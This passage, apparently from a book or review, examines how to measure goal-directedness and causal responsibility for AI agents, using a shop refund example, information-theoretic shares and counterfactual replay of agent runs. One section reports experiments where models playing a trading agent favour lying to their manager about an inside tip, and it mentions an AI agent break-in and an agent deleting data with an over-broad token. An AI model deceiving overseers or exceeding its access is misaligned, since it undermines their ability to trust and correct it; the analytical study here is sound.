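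*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to an adaptation test. The researchers gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small maze and had it move to a goal one step at a time. In one maze, the model needed a key to get through a locked door, and it picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17 percent of runs. So the model mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal.

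The key still had some influence on the model's moves even when it was useless. In the maze without a door, 75 percent of the model's wrong moves went towards the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the time. The experiment also wasn't designed as an adaptation test. Removing the door changed the map as well as what the key could do, so the model may have responded partly to how the maze looked. A cleaner test would keep the same map and change only the instructions about what a key does.

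A failed adaptation test can mean that the agent couldn't work out the new consequences, or that it could have but didn't use the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a way to tell these apart. They compare a model's actual performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

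In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks using noisy measurements. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model using all its measuring skill would average 17, and the model actually averages 16. Its score is then 1/2. Everitt and colleagues estimated measuring skill by asking each model only to find the height of a block. They tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Those models are long out of date, but the method would still work for the shop. A tester could ask the agent what a changed tool description implies, then check whether the agent acts on that implication while handling complaints.

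The tester sets the goal in these tasks, so the score measures how fully a model pursues someone else's goal. An agent told to "refund order 114 in full" could score very high while choosing almost nothing itself.

### Measuring a goal by prediction

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues wanted one that comes in degrees, and they started from another of Dennett's ideas, that we may treat a system as having a goal to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does.

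Their version of the mouse story has no ice. The mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. Someone who thinks the mouse moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5. Someone who thinks it wants the cheese but makes mistakes can predict the 80/20 split and scores −0.50 on average. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0, and one that always went to the cheese would have 0.69. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also have 0.69, because the measure shows only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

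Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal region in a grid without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to three, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8, although a fourth square raised it slightly to 18.9. More policies reach a larger region, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. Similarly, many different friendly replies might keep a customer from leaving, so success in version 3 would be weak evidence of that goal. Paying exactly 900 euros on order 114 is much stronger evidence of a goal, but in version 1 the goal was the employee's.

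The score depends on the choice of variables. If a system's "goal" may be to produce its own outputs, any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model against its own text would be pointless. The measure also covers only the conditions in which someone has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* could separate a system's real goals from goals that merely fit its past behaviour.

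### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Kenton and colleagues concede that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision that aims at correct readings. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings makes the blueprint a decision that aims at a certain kind of thermometer.

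They deny that these results contradict each other. When the blueprint is missing, the mechanism for the thermometer covers the whole process that produced it, including the designer. That is a fair reply, but it creates a problem in the refund example. Suppose a tester models only the agent's payment call and the customer's reaction. In version 1, the tester would classify the call as a decision and attribute the employee's adaptation to the agent, because the employee would have ordered something else if refunds had upset customers.

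Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the concession into a general objection. They take agency to require a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and adaptation. They argue that each of these depends on a prior choice, and that the choice is arbitrary:

- The boundary around a person holding a stick could include the stick or leave it out.
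- Whether an action originates in the system depends on the causal variables, for which they cite the concession in *Discovering Agents*.
- Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive, but it also looks fixed, because the same input always gets the same output.

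The last of these is the puzzle about the language model with fixed weights. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. In their version of the mouse story, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, and the algorithms from *Discovering Agents* find no agent. If a modeller redraws it with mechanism variables, the algorithms find one.

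One reply is that a result can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but either measurement can be wrong. Similarly, once two testers agree on the variables, an experiment can settle whether a thermostat adapts. Abel and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they regard how to choose a good frame as an open problem and suggest that the most useful frame might be the one that predicts best.

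Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to use only variables they know how to measure and set. Each variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. Prompts, tool calls and permissions meet these conditions better than most things do. But a model of the shop that leaves out the employee also meets them, so they don't determine who belongs in the diagram.

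Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar objection about goals. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, now or later, for food or to keep it from another mouse. They find no principled place to stop adding detail to the goal.

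But an experiment could answer many of their questions. We can swap the piece of cheese to find out whether the mouse wants that particular one. We can tell the shop's agent that refunds close complaints but drive customers away, and see whether it still offers them, to find out whether it wants loyal customers or closed complaints. Such experiments can't rule out every finer description of the goal, however many we run, but a shop owner only needs to rule out the few that matter.

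Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, each must reason about what the other will do and what the other expects it to do, and this calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The proof in *Discovering Agents* allows for several agents but assumes that they all solve this problem perfectly.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. They did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were simple and researchers can examine more than the weights. Arghal and colleagues examined their model's internal activity instead and recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness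 may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

### Where the goal came from

A system can adapt skilfully in pursuit of a goal that someone else gave it. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that no experiment known to the author shows that a deceptive objective is a model's own. The argument rests partly on tests of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, an automated trader that had acted on an inside tip. Alpha's manager, Amy, asked whether Alpha had received non-public information, and Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the false answer.

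In some runs, the prompt said that Amy already knew about the tip, so a lie could not mislead her. When Amy did not know, preference for the lie was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The models therefore responded to a change in what lying would achieve, much as the adaptation test requires. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording.

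Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns. Hiding the tip protected Alpha's gains in some runs and forfeited them in others. A system that was really pursuing returns should have become more honest when lying cost money. Instead, the objective made both models favour the lie more in both cases. With Gemma, the increase was 12 points when lying protected the gains and 3 when it forfeited them, and with Qwen it was 9 and 4. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the payoffs. The adaptation test most needs a change that the system has registered, and this experiment may have lacked one.

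Even a clear result would not show whether an objective came from the prompt, the training data, or the harness, the software that keeps calling the model until a task is finished. Shkolnikov applies this point to the break-in at Hugging Face, where the prompt set the objective and the harness kept the agents going. On this view, the incident is strong evidence of what the agents could do and of the risk they posed, but not of malice.

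Shkolnikov's standard is hard for anything to meet. People get many of their goals from upbringing and employers. Shkolnikov accepts that bacteria and Venus flytraps have biological objectives, but those came from evolution. It isn't obvious why objectives that come from training should be treated differently.

A system can have delegated autonomy without generating its own goal. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means (finding a way to reach a given goal) from autonomy in ends (generating the goal). An agent told to "keep customers from leaving" needs only autonomy in means to pick order 114. The agents in the Hugging Face attack could also have received their objective from OpenAI and still have chosen a break-in as the means.

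### An agent in every version

Suppose a fault in the shop's payment tool shifts the order numbers by one, so that a call for order 114 pays the customer on order 115, and the developers warn the agent about it. In version 1, where the employee typed "refund order 114 in full", a capable agent would enter 113 so that the right customer got the money. It would pass the adaptation test because it changed its policy when the consequences of its actions changed. A till with a refund button would fail because it would not make the correction.

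The employee passes as well, since she would write a different message if she learned that refunds drove customers away. The results are the same in all three versions:

| Party | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| AI agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Payment tool, on its own | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

The adaptation test improves on the but-for test, which treats the AI agent and a till alike. But it only identifies who is an agent, so it can't determine whose action the refund was. In version 1, for example, the AI agent adapts in order to carry out a choice the employee has already made.

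Telling only one party about a change would distinguish the versions, as it did when only one party knew that the bank had returned the money. But news that refunds drive customers away would test only who controls the choice of remedy. The choice of customer and the choice of amount would each need a separate experiment, and the results could differ.

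## Measuring how much of an action each party settles

Testing each detail of a refund separately gives a list of results but no overall answer. To compare an employee who left one detail open with another who left three, we need a measure of how much of the action each party settled.

### The major and the sergeant

In 1973, Lewis asked whether an effect would have happened without its cause. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), he also considered how and when the effect happened. On this account, one event influences another if a substantial range of changes to the first, none too distant from what actually happened, would have changed whether, how or when the second happened.

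In Lewis's example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept quiet, so removing one order at a time shows no difference between the officers. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

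In agent pipelines, too, some parties outrank others. Suppose the developer's standing instructions and the employee's message both call for a refund on order 114, and the model follows the developer when the two conflict. If only one of the instructions is removed, the refund still goes out. Changing the developer's instruction to "send a voucher" changes the remedy, but making the same change to the employee's message does not. The developer therefore settled the remedy, even though the employee gave a precise instruction.

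Influence comes in degrees, which Lewis describes as rough and multidimensional. The degree of influence depends on how many changes to the cause we consider, how varied those changes are, and how much the effect differs. Lewis needs degrees because almost everything has a slight influence. Even the gravity of a distant planet alters the path of Suzy's rock a little.

The philosopher James Woodward calls a related idea specificity. A radio's on-off switch and its tuning dial both affect what we hear, but only the dial selects the station. The instruction "Refund order 114 in full" works like the dial, because changing the order number changes which order is refunded. "Keep customers from leaving" works more like the switch, because it prompts the AI to act but leaves it to choose how.

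Lewis's limit on distance also helps answer the objection that the employee in version 3 could have typed "refund order 115 in full", because that message is far from the one she sent. But Lewis gives no scale for distance, and he accepts that our answers can vary with our mood. For example, if a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high wall with a window behind it, whether we say he saved the window depends on how seriously we take the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall.

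### Necessary and sufficient, by degrees

A simple measure of degree is the change in an action's probability. Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that separate what the but-for test combines. R₁ is whether the refund would go out with the employee's message, and R₀ is whether it would go out without it. As before, U is whether she wrote and R is whether the refund went out.

- **Probability of necessity:** P(R₀ = 0 | U = 1, R = 1). She wrote and the refund went out. How likely is it that there would have been no refund without her message?
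- **Probability of sufficiency:** P(R₁ = 1 | U = 0, R = 0). She didn't write and there was no refund. How likely is it that her message would have produced one?

Suppose the shop has eight open orders and four remedies (a full refund, a half refund, a voucher and a replacement), and the agent picks evenly among whatever the message leaves open. The probability of necessity is 1 in all three versions, since the agent does nothing without a message. The probability of sufficiency for a full refund on order 114 is 1 in version 1, 1/4 in version 2 and 1/32 in version 3. These two probabilities resemble Himmelreich's two conditions for a commander's control, and again only sufficiency differs between the versions.

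The result depends on how we describe the outcome. If we ask only whether some customer receives something, all three messages are sufficient. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) makes a similar point about causes, noting that it is trivially true that a prompt affects whether a model writes about sports, and that we want to know which prompts do. Sufficiency is also less useful when applied to the agent, because once the employee has written something, a call to the payment tool is enough for the refund in every version, including version 1, where the agent only obeys.

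Repeated runs may not reveal either probability. In the earlier example, the agent still paid in 40 runs out of 100 under better instructions. If it paid in 60 out of 100 under careless ones, and better instructions never cause a payment that careless ones would have avoided, the probability of necessity is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or 1/3. But if the 40 payments came in exactly the runs where careless instructions would have led to no payment, better instructions would have prevented all 60 of the original payments, and the probability would be 1. The rates alone allow any value from 1/3 to 1, so a court can't use them to decide whether better instructions would more likely than not have prevented a particular payment. A tester can narrow the range by rerunning each case with the same random numbers.

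### Counting the bits

Information theory offers a way to add up an action's details. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. More generally, the uncertainty about an action A, called its entropy, is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. The information that the employee's message U carries about the action is the amount by which knowing the message reduces this uncertainty:

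I(U; A) = H(A) − H(A | U)

*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) used information theory in this way to measure how specific a cause is. Its example was DNA's role in a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA.

With eight orders and four remedies, all equally likely, the action carries 3 + 2 = 5 bits. We also assume that the employee is equally likely to name any order and remedy in version 1, and any order in version 2.

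| | Version 1: names the order and the remedy | Version 2: names only the order | Version 3: names neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the employee's message | 5 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Left to the agent | 0 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Employee's share | 100% | 60% | 0% |

This is the first test to place the three versions on a scale from tool use to delegated autonomy. The figures are averages over many messages, but the same sum works for a single one. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate how improbable a text is for a model with and without the person's prompt. The person's share is

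(log₂ 1/p(text) − log₂ 1/p(text | prompt)) / log₂ 1/p(text)

For the refund in version 2, the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/4, which gives (5 − 2)/5, or 60 percent again.

Xie and colleagues had language models write poems, news articles and abstracts from inputs that ranged from a full draft to a bare title or subject. The measured human contribution fell as the input became less detailed. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the measure 96 percent of the time about which text had the larger human contribution. However, the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the agreement rate doesn't cover pairs with closer scores.

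Shares calculated from ordinary logs can mislead. Suppose customers with broken kettles always get replacements, and the employee always types "send a replacement" for them. Her messages will predict the remedy perfectly even if the agent ignores them and decides from the complaints. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, give the example of an ice-cream shop. The number of people wearing shorts carries more information about sales than advertising does (0.56 bits against 0.41), but only because warm weather affects both shorts and sales. They propose measuring how much uncertainty about the outcome remains, on average, after an intervention. In the kettle case, a tester would type remedies at random and see whether the agent followed them.

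### When the machine advises and a person acts

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the other end, with the uncertainty that remains once we know everything the machine did. If Z is the final action and Y stands for all the automation's information, analysis and choices, the person's share of causal responsibility is

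Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

A share of 0 means that the automation's behaviour fully predicts the action, and a share of 1 means that it doesn't help predict the action at all. Douer and Meyer wanted a measure that averages over future cases, to help with design. They considered 1/(k + 1) measures like Chockler and Halpern's unsuitable because these apply to one known set of past actions.

They applied the formula to a weapon system that classifies what it detects as a target or not. An operator sees the classification, observes some different property of the object, and decides whether to fire. In their calculations, one object in five was a real target, and both the operator and the machine made mistakes. The operator's share depended mainly on which of them was better at telling targets from other objects:

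- When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. At more than three times, it was close to zero.
- When the machine's sensitivity was less than a third of the operator's, the operator's share was close to 100 percent.
- When they were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 percent, and when they were equally poor it was 60 to 80 percent, because poor advice gave the operator little reason to change her mind.

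The operator had the final word throughout. But a sensible operator almost always follows a much better classifier, so her decisions add little to what the machine has already determined. Her share rose when she and the machine's designers disagreed about how bad the possible mistakes were. When the machine was three times as sensitive as she was, a large disagreement raised her share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

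These are calculations rather than observations of real operators. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator makes the best use of her information, that the system's behaviour doesn't drift over time, and that the system contains no internal noise. The last assumption matters a great deal because random errors can add to the operator's measured share. Suppose the shop's agent recommends a refund half the time and a voucher the other half, and the employee means to follow every recommendation but clicks the wrong button one time in ten. Her slips alone then give her a 47 percent share.

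### Shared bits and joint bits

Douer and Meyer's formula, applied unchanged to version 1, gives the employee a share of zero, although her message settled all 5 bits. The formula treats the automation's choices, including the tool call, as known, and once the call is known, nothing about the payment remains uncertain. The message and the call carry the same 5 bits, and the formula assigns them all to the automation. That makes sense when a machine advises and a person acts last, but it gives the wrong result when the machine is carrying out a person's command.

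*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) gives a fuller breakdown of the information that causes carry. Information is unique if only one cause carries it, redundant if several causes each carry it, and synergistic if it appears only when we consider the causes together. The 5 bits in version 1 are redundant.

Synergy causes a different problem. Suppose the agent proposes a refund or a voucher, each half the time. The employee, without seeing the proposal, ticks either "as proposed" or "the other one", also half the time each. The customer gets a refund if the agent proposes one and the employee ticks "as proposed", or if the agent proposes a voucher and she ticks "the other one". The outcome is an exclusive-or of the two choices. If we know only the proposal or only the tick, a refund and a voucher are still equally likely. Each choice alone therefore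 carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, while the two together carry 1 bit.

Both parties pass the but-for test here, because changing either choice alone would have changed the remedy. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the employee 100 percent, and reversing the roles gives the agent 100 percent. Shapley shares, which divide a joint result according to what each party adds, would give each half a bit.

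Now suppose the employee sees the proposal before she ticks. She wants to give a refund in half of the cases and a voucher in the other half, whatever the agent proposes, and she always gets the remedy she wants. By Lewis's 1973 standard, she has complete control over the choice between them. The tick alone still provides 0 bits of information about the remedy, because its effect depends on the proposal. To find the missing bit, we have to compare the remedy with what she wanted, but a log records only what she ticked.

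### A decision or a roll of the dice

In version 2, the employee's message leaves 2 bits to the agent. An agent that studies the complaint and finds the most suitable remedy gets those 2 bits, and so does one that picks a remedy at random. To separate them, we can add the facts of the complaint, C, to the calculation:

H(A) = I(U; A) + I(C; A | U) + H(A | U, C)

The three terms measure how much of the action the message settles, how much the facts settle once we know the message, and how much is left to chance. If the complaints that call for each of the four remedies are equally common, the message settles 3 of each agent's 5 bits. The facts settle the other 2 for the careful agent, while the random agent leaves them to chance.

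This separation is easier with language models than with people. In the method that Farzaneh and colleagues used, the model adds a random number to the log-probability of each possible next word or word fragment and picks the one with the highest total. A tester can change the complaint, reuse the same random numbers, and attribute any difference in the remedy to the changed complaint.

The careful agent contributed a rule for matching remedies to complaints, but that rule carries no information in this calculation because it is the same in every run. The careful agent's 2 bits came from the customer's complaint, and the random agent's came from chance, so by this measure neither agent seems to have contributed anything of its own. To give the rule a share, we would have to vary it too, for instance by substituting a different model, and the result would then depend on which other models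 we considered.

### How many alternatives were there?

Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined until we assign a probability to each state of the cause. These probabilities affect each party's share. If the shop had 1,024 open orders instead of eight, naming the order would settle 10 bits, and the employee's share in version 2 would rise from 60 to 83 percent, even though she would have typed the same words and the same customer would have received the same 900 euros.

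Each party's share depends on the probabilities of the options as well as their number. Suppose the agent gives a full refund for 97 percent of complaints and each of the other remedies for 1 percent. The uncertainty about the remedy falls from 2 bits to 0.24, and the employee's share rises to 93 percent. That may be fair if she knows the agent's habits, since she can expect a refund when she sends the message. If she doesn't know them, she gets credit for a preference that came from the developer or the training data.

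Measuring in bits also doesn't account for how much each detail matters. If the agent is equally likely to choose any of 256 wordings for the email to the customer, the wording adds 8 bits to the action, and the employee's share in version 2 drops to 23 percent. Leaving out the wording is reasonable, but it requires a judgment about which details matter. A shop could at least take the probabilities from its own records and fix the list of details before a dispute begins, so that neither side can choose the range that suits it.

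### Rare commands and empowerment

Suppose the shop's owner can type "stop" to halt all payments, and does so on one day in a hundred. Knowing whether she typed it gives only 0.08 bits of information about what the agent does, compared with 3 bits for an order number. If the agent's action has 5 bits of entropy on the other 99 days, her command accounts for less than 2 percent of the total, even though it completely determines the action on the day she uses it.

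One remedy is to score the particular command instead of the average. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) measures the influence of a specific value of a cause by comparing what happens under it with what would have happened in the natural course of events. By this measure, "stop" scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, on the day the owner types it, and her silence scores about 0.01 bits on each of the other days. The average of the two scores, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.08 bits.

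Another remedy is to measure what the owner could do. Empowerment is the most information that a party's choices can carry into later states of the world:

empowerment = max over p(u) of I(U; S)

Here U is the party's choice, S is a later state, and p(u) is how often the party makes each choice. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes an agent with 100 possible actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses evenly among all 100, its action carries about 0.08 bits of information about the later state. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the one action with a different effect half the time. If we look only at whether payments stop, the owner's empowerment is also 1 bit, no matter how rarely she uses the command.

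But empowerment measures how much power a party has, and in the refund example we want to know how much the party used. The employee can name any order and any remedy, so her empowerment is 5 bits in all three versions. The legal test of the right to control had the same limitation.

### Estimates for language model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure something closer to the power an agent actually uses. Their "effective empowerment" is the average information that an action carries about a later state, given the current state. They calculate it for the agent's actual behaviour instead of searching for the most informative choices. Counting states directly is impractical because the same situation can be described in many different words, so they train a neural network to predict which later observations follow which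 actions. In small text games where they could also calculate exact values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

Agents that reasoned before acting had higher effective empowerment. In a grid of movable boxes, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. In another experiment, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shop's website before they could manage the shop. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11 (the approximation can produce negative values). A monitor that watched for such jumps in estimated empowerment might have noticed the PocketOS agent picking up a token with power over the whole account.

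The estimates were less reliable on a customer-service benchmark, the setting closest to the shop, where Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 model. On airline tasks, larger models scored higher on both empowerment and performance. On retail tasks, all three models failed at least 93 percent of the time. The smaller models had higher empowerment on these tasks because they invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages but did not help any customer.

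The estimates also do not separate the agent's choices from the user's. The estimator uses only observations and actions, not the goals the agent received. If one employee asks for a refund on order 114 and another for a voucher on order 115, an obedient agent will act differently in the two runs. Unless the observations include those requests, the estimate of the agent's influence will include that difference. To isolate the agent's influence, a tester would have to compare runs that began with the same instruction.

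## Replaying agent runs to find the step that mattered

Estimates of influence average over many runs, but after a bad payment the shop has one run to explain, and its developers want to know which step to fix. The log lists every step but doesn't show what would have happened if one had gone differently. With a person, we can only guess. An agent is software, so a tester can carry out the but-for test by restoring the run to an earlier step, changing something there, and running it forward again.

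### Restore, change, continue

In version 2 of the refund, the employee typed "resolve the complaint on order 114". To replay the run from a chosen step, the tester restores the shop's database to its state before that step and gives the model the same conversation up to that point. The tester then makes one change and lets the agent finish. The payment tool has to be a dummy, because the real one would send the customer another 900 euros.

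The change can be of three kinds, and each answers a different question:

- **Insert a correct action.** The tester makes the agent offer a voucher instead of a refund. This shows whether someone could have rescued the run at that step. The tester has to decide what counts as correct, so the result depends on the choice of contrast.
- **Redraw the action.** The same model chooses again from the same position. This shows how easily the agent could have done something else.
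- **Edit what the model saw.** The tester changes the complaint, a search result or an earlier message, and leaves the choice to the model. This shows what the agent was responding to.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) sorts edits of the third kind into four classes. A tester can repair earlier mistakes in the record, attribute the same words to a different speaker, replace the record with filler of the same length, or insert an error that never happened. The paper cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models read identical false claims, presented sometimes as their own reasoning and sometimes as a message from a user or a tool. Changing the apparent speaker raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points.

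Edits can also create situations that would never arise. If the tester deletes a mistaken refund from the conversation but leaves it in the database, the two will contradict each other, and the agent's behaviour will reveal little about the original run.

### Fresh luck or the same luck

Rerunning a step with fresh random numbers shows how often the agent would pay. To find out whether a different prompt would have prevented a particular payment, the tester has to change the prompt and keep the original random numbers.

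Farzaneh and colleagues did this with the Gumbel-max method, in which the model picks the option i with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the option's probability and gᵢ is a random number from a bell-like curve named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The prompt affects only p, and luck affects only g.

Suppose careless instructions lead to a refund in 60 percent of runs and a voucher in 40 percent, while better instructions reverse the two figures. One afternoon, the random numbers are 0.5 for the refund and 0.3 for the voucher:

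| | Refund | Voucher | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless instructions | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | Refund |
| Better instructions | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | Voucher |

Better instructions would have prevented this refund. If the refund's random number had been 1.5, the agent would have issued the refund under either the careless or the better instructions. On a third of the afternoons when careless instructions led to a refund, better ones would have prevented it.

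A third is also the lowest value that the two rates allow, and Gumbel-max guarantees this result. Under Gumbel-max, the choice changes only if another option has become more likely relative to the chosen one, so better instructions never cause a refund that careless ones would have avoided. A different way of turning random numbers into choices could have the same rates and give a different answer, so the tester needs to use the sampler that the agent actually ran on.

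Companies that host models rarely make exact replay easy. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and the answers differed in all four comparable pairs of calls. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced exactly. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models can vary even with randomness set to zero, because the arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

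Reusing the same random numbers is also less meaningful for long replies. The model draws new random numbers for every word or word fragment, so if a changed prompt alters the third word, the later numbers apply to choices in a different sentence. Abstract counterfactuals avoid this problem by working with actions instead of words. A tester sorts the possible replies by what they do, such as paying a refund or sending a voucher, and asks which kind of action the agent would have taken, though this requires someone to choose the categories.

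### Guessing the decisive error

Most research on finding the step that mattered has not used replay. The field's best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), covers failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language model agents share a task. Methods tested on it use the log of a failed run to identify the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the task would succeed after replacing that step's action with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and running the rest again. The step to find is the earliest decisive error. This definition is counterfactual, but the annotators judged from the logs rather than rerunning anything. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The best of the first methods identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent of the time.

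Scores have risen since then. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read each log, then trained a small network on the model's internal activity to rank the steps. The paper also tested this method on the successor benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 labelled failures. The table gives the percentage of failures for which the first guess was the labelled step.

| Method | Who&When, generated systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro |
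|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other failures from the same benchmark, so the results in the last column may not mean the problem is solved. Who&When Pro creates each failure by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error. The error's location is therefore known, without the doubts annotators had. But a network trained on thousands of such failures may partly have learned what injected errors look like, and natural mistakes could look different.

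Other recent methods ask a model to imagine the correction. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have one model propose a culprit and several others check it, then train the first model on the others' comments. With a small Qwen model, this method found the right agent in 69 percent of failures of the generated systems and the right step in 38 percent. They acknowledge that their judge never carries out the correction. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how an error spreads through the log, then ask a model what would have followed if up to four candidate steps had gone right. They report beating the previous best by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When.

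These scores measure agreement with annotators, who were also imagining corrections, so the scores give no direct evidence of what a correction would have done. The definition also assumes that one correction is enough. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to failures with several joint causes by picking the step whose correction would help most. *AgenTracer* used counterfactual replay and injected faults to produce its training labels, which is closer to a real test.

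### Five ways to change a run

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, from June 2026, carries out the counterfactuals. It treats a run as a structural causal model in which each action depends on everything the model has seen so far, and it offers five interventions. They are easiest to see on the PocketOS deletion:

- **Redraw the action.** Return to the mismatched credential and let the same model choose again.
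- **Force an action.** Make the agent stop and ask a person.
- **Change an observation.** Let the agent search the files, but return no token.
- **Change the context.** Add a stricter rule about deletions to the agent's instructions.
- **Change the model.** Let a different model take over from that step.

Most of these correspond to a party on the but-for list, such as whoever kept the token or trained the model. Shah has not run this case. Replaying it would require the original model and a copy of PocketOS's systems as they were that Friday.

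Shah's method relies on resampling a step because doing so doesn't require an outside standard for the correct action. The tester keeps all the steps before the chosen one, resamples that step many times, and runs each version to the end. The result is a proportion, such as bad outcomes in 30 percent of the reruns, with a margin of error.

Redrawing an early step can make it look more important than it was, because the agent also has to choose all the later steps again. Suppose the shop's agent starts by writing "Good afternoon" to the customer and later gives a refund when another remedy would have been better. If the tester redraws the greeting, the agent also gets another chance to choose the remedy. Many reruns therefore end better, and the greeting appears to be a cause of the refund.

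Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, assigns blame to the last step where redrawing the agent's choice still makes a detectable difference to the outcome. After that step, the same agent would reach the same outcome however many times it chose again. Under this rule the greeting is not to blame, because redrawing the remedy, a later step, also makes a difference.

### One refund, three culprits

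The point of commitment and the earliest decisive error can be different steps. Go back to version 2, and to the shop's rule about offering a voucher first. The agent's run has three steps:

1. It opens the complaint, but not the shop's rules.
2. It decides on a full refund.
3. It calls the payment tool.

Suppose the agent opens the rules in half of all runs, and in those runs it always offers a voucher. When it doesn't open them, it chooses a refund 60 percent of the time and a voucher otherwise. Once it has chosen a refund, it always pays it.

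| Step | If the tester inserts a correct action | Refunds if the agent redraws the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens only the complaint | It reads the rules, so no refund | 30% |
| 2. Decides on a refund | It decides on a voucher, so no refund | 60% |
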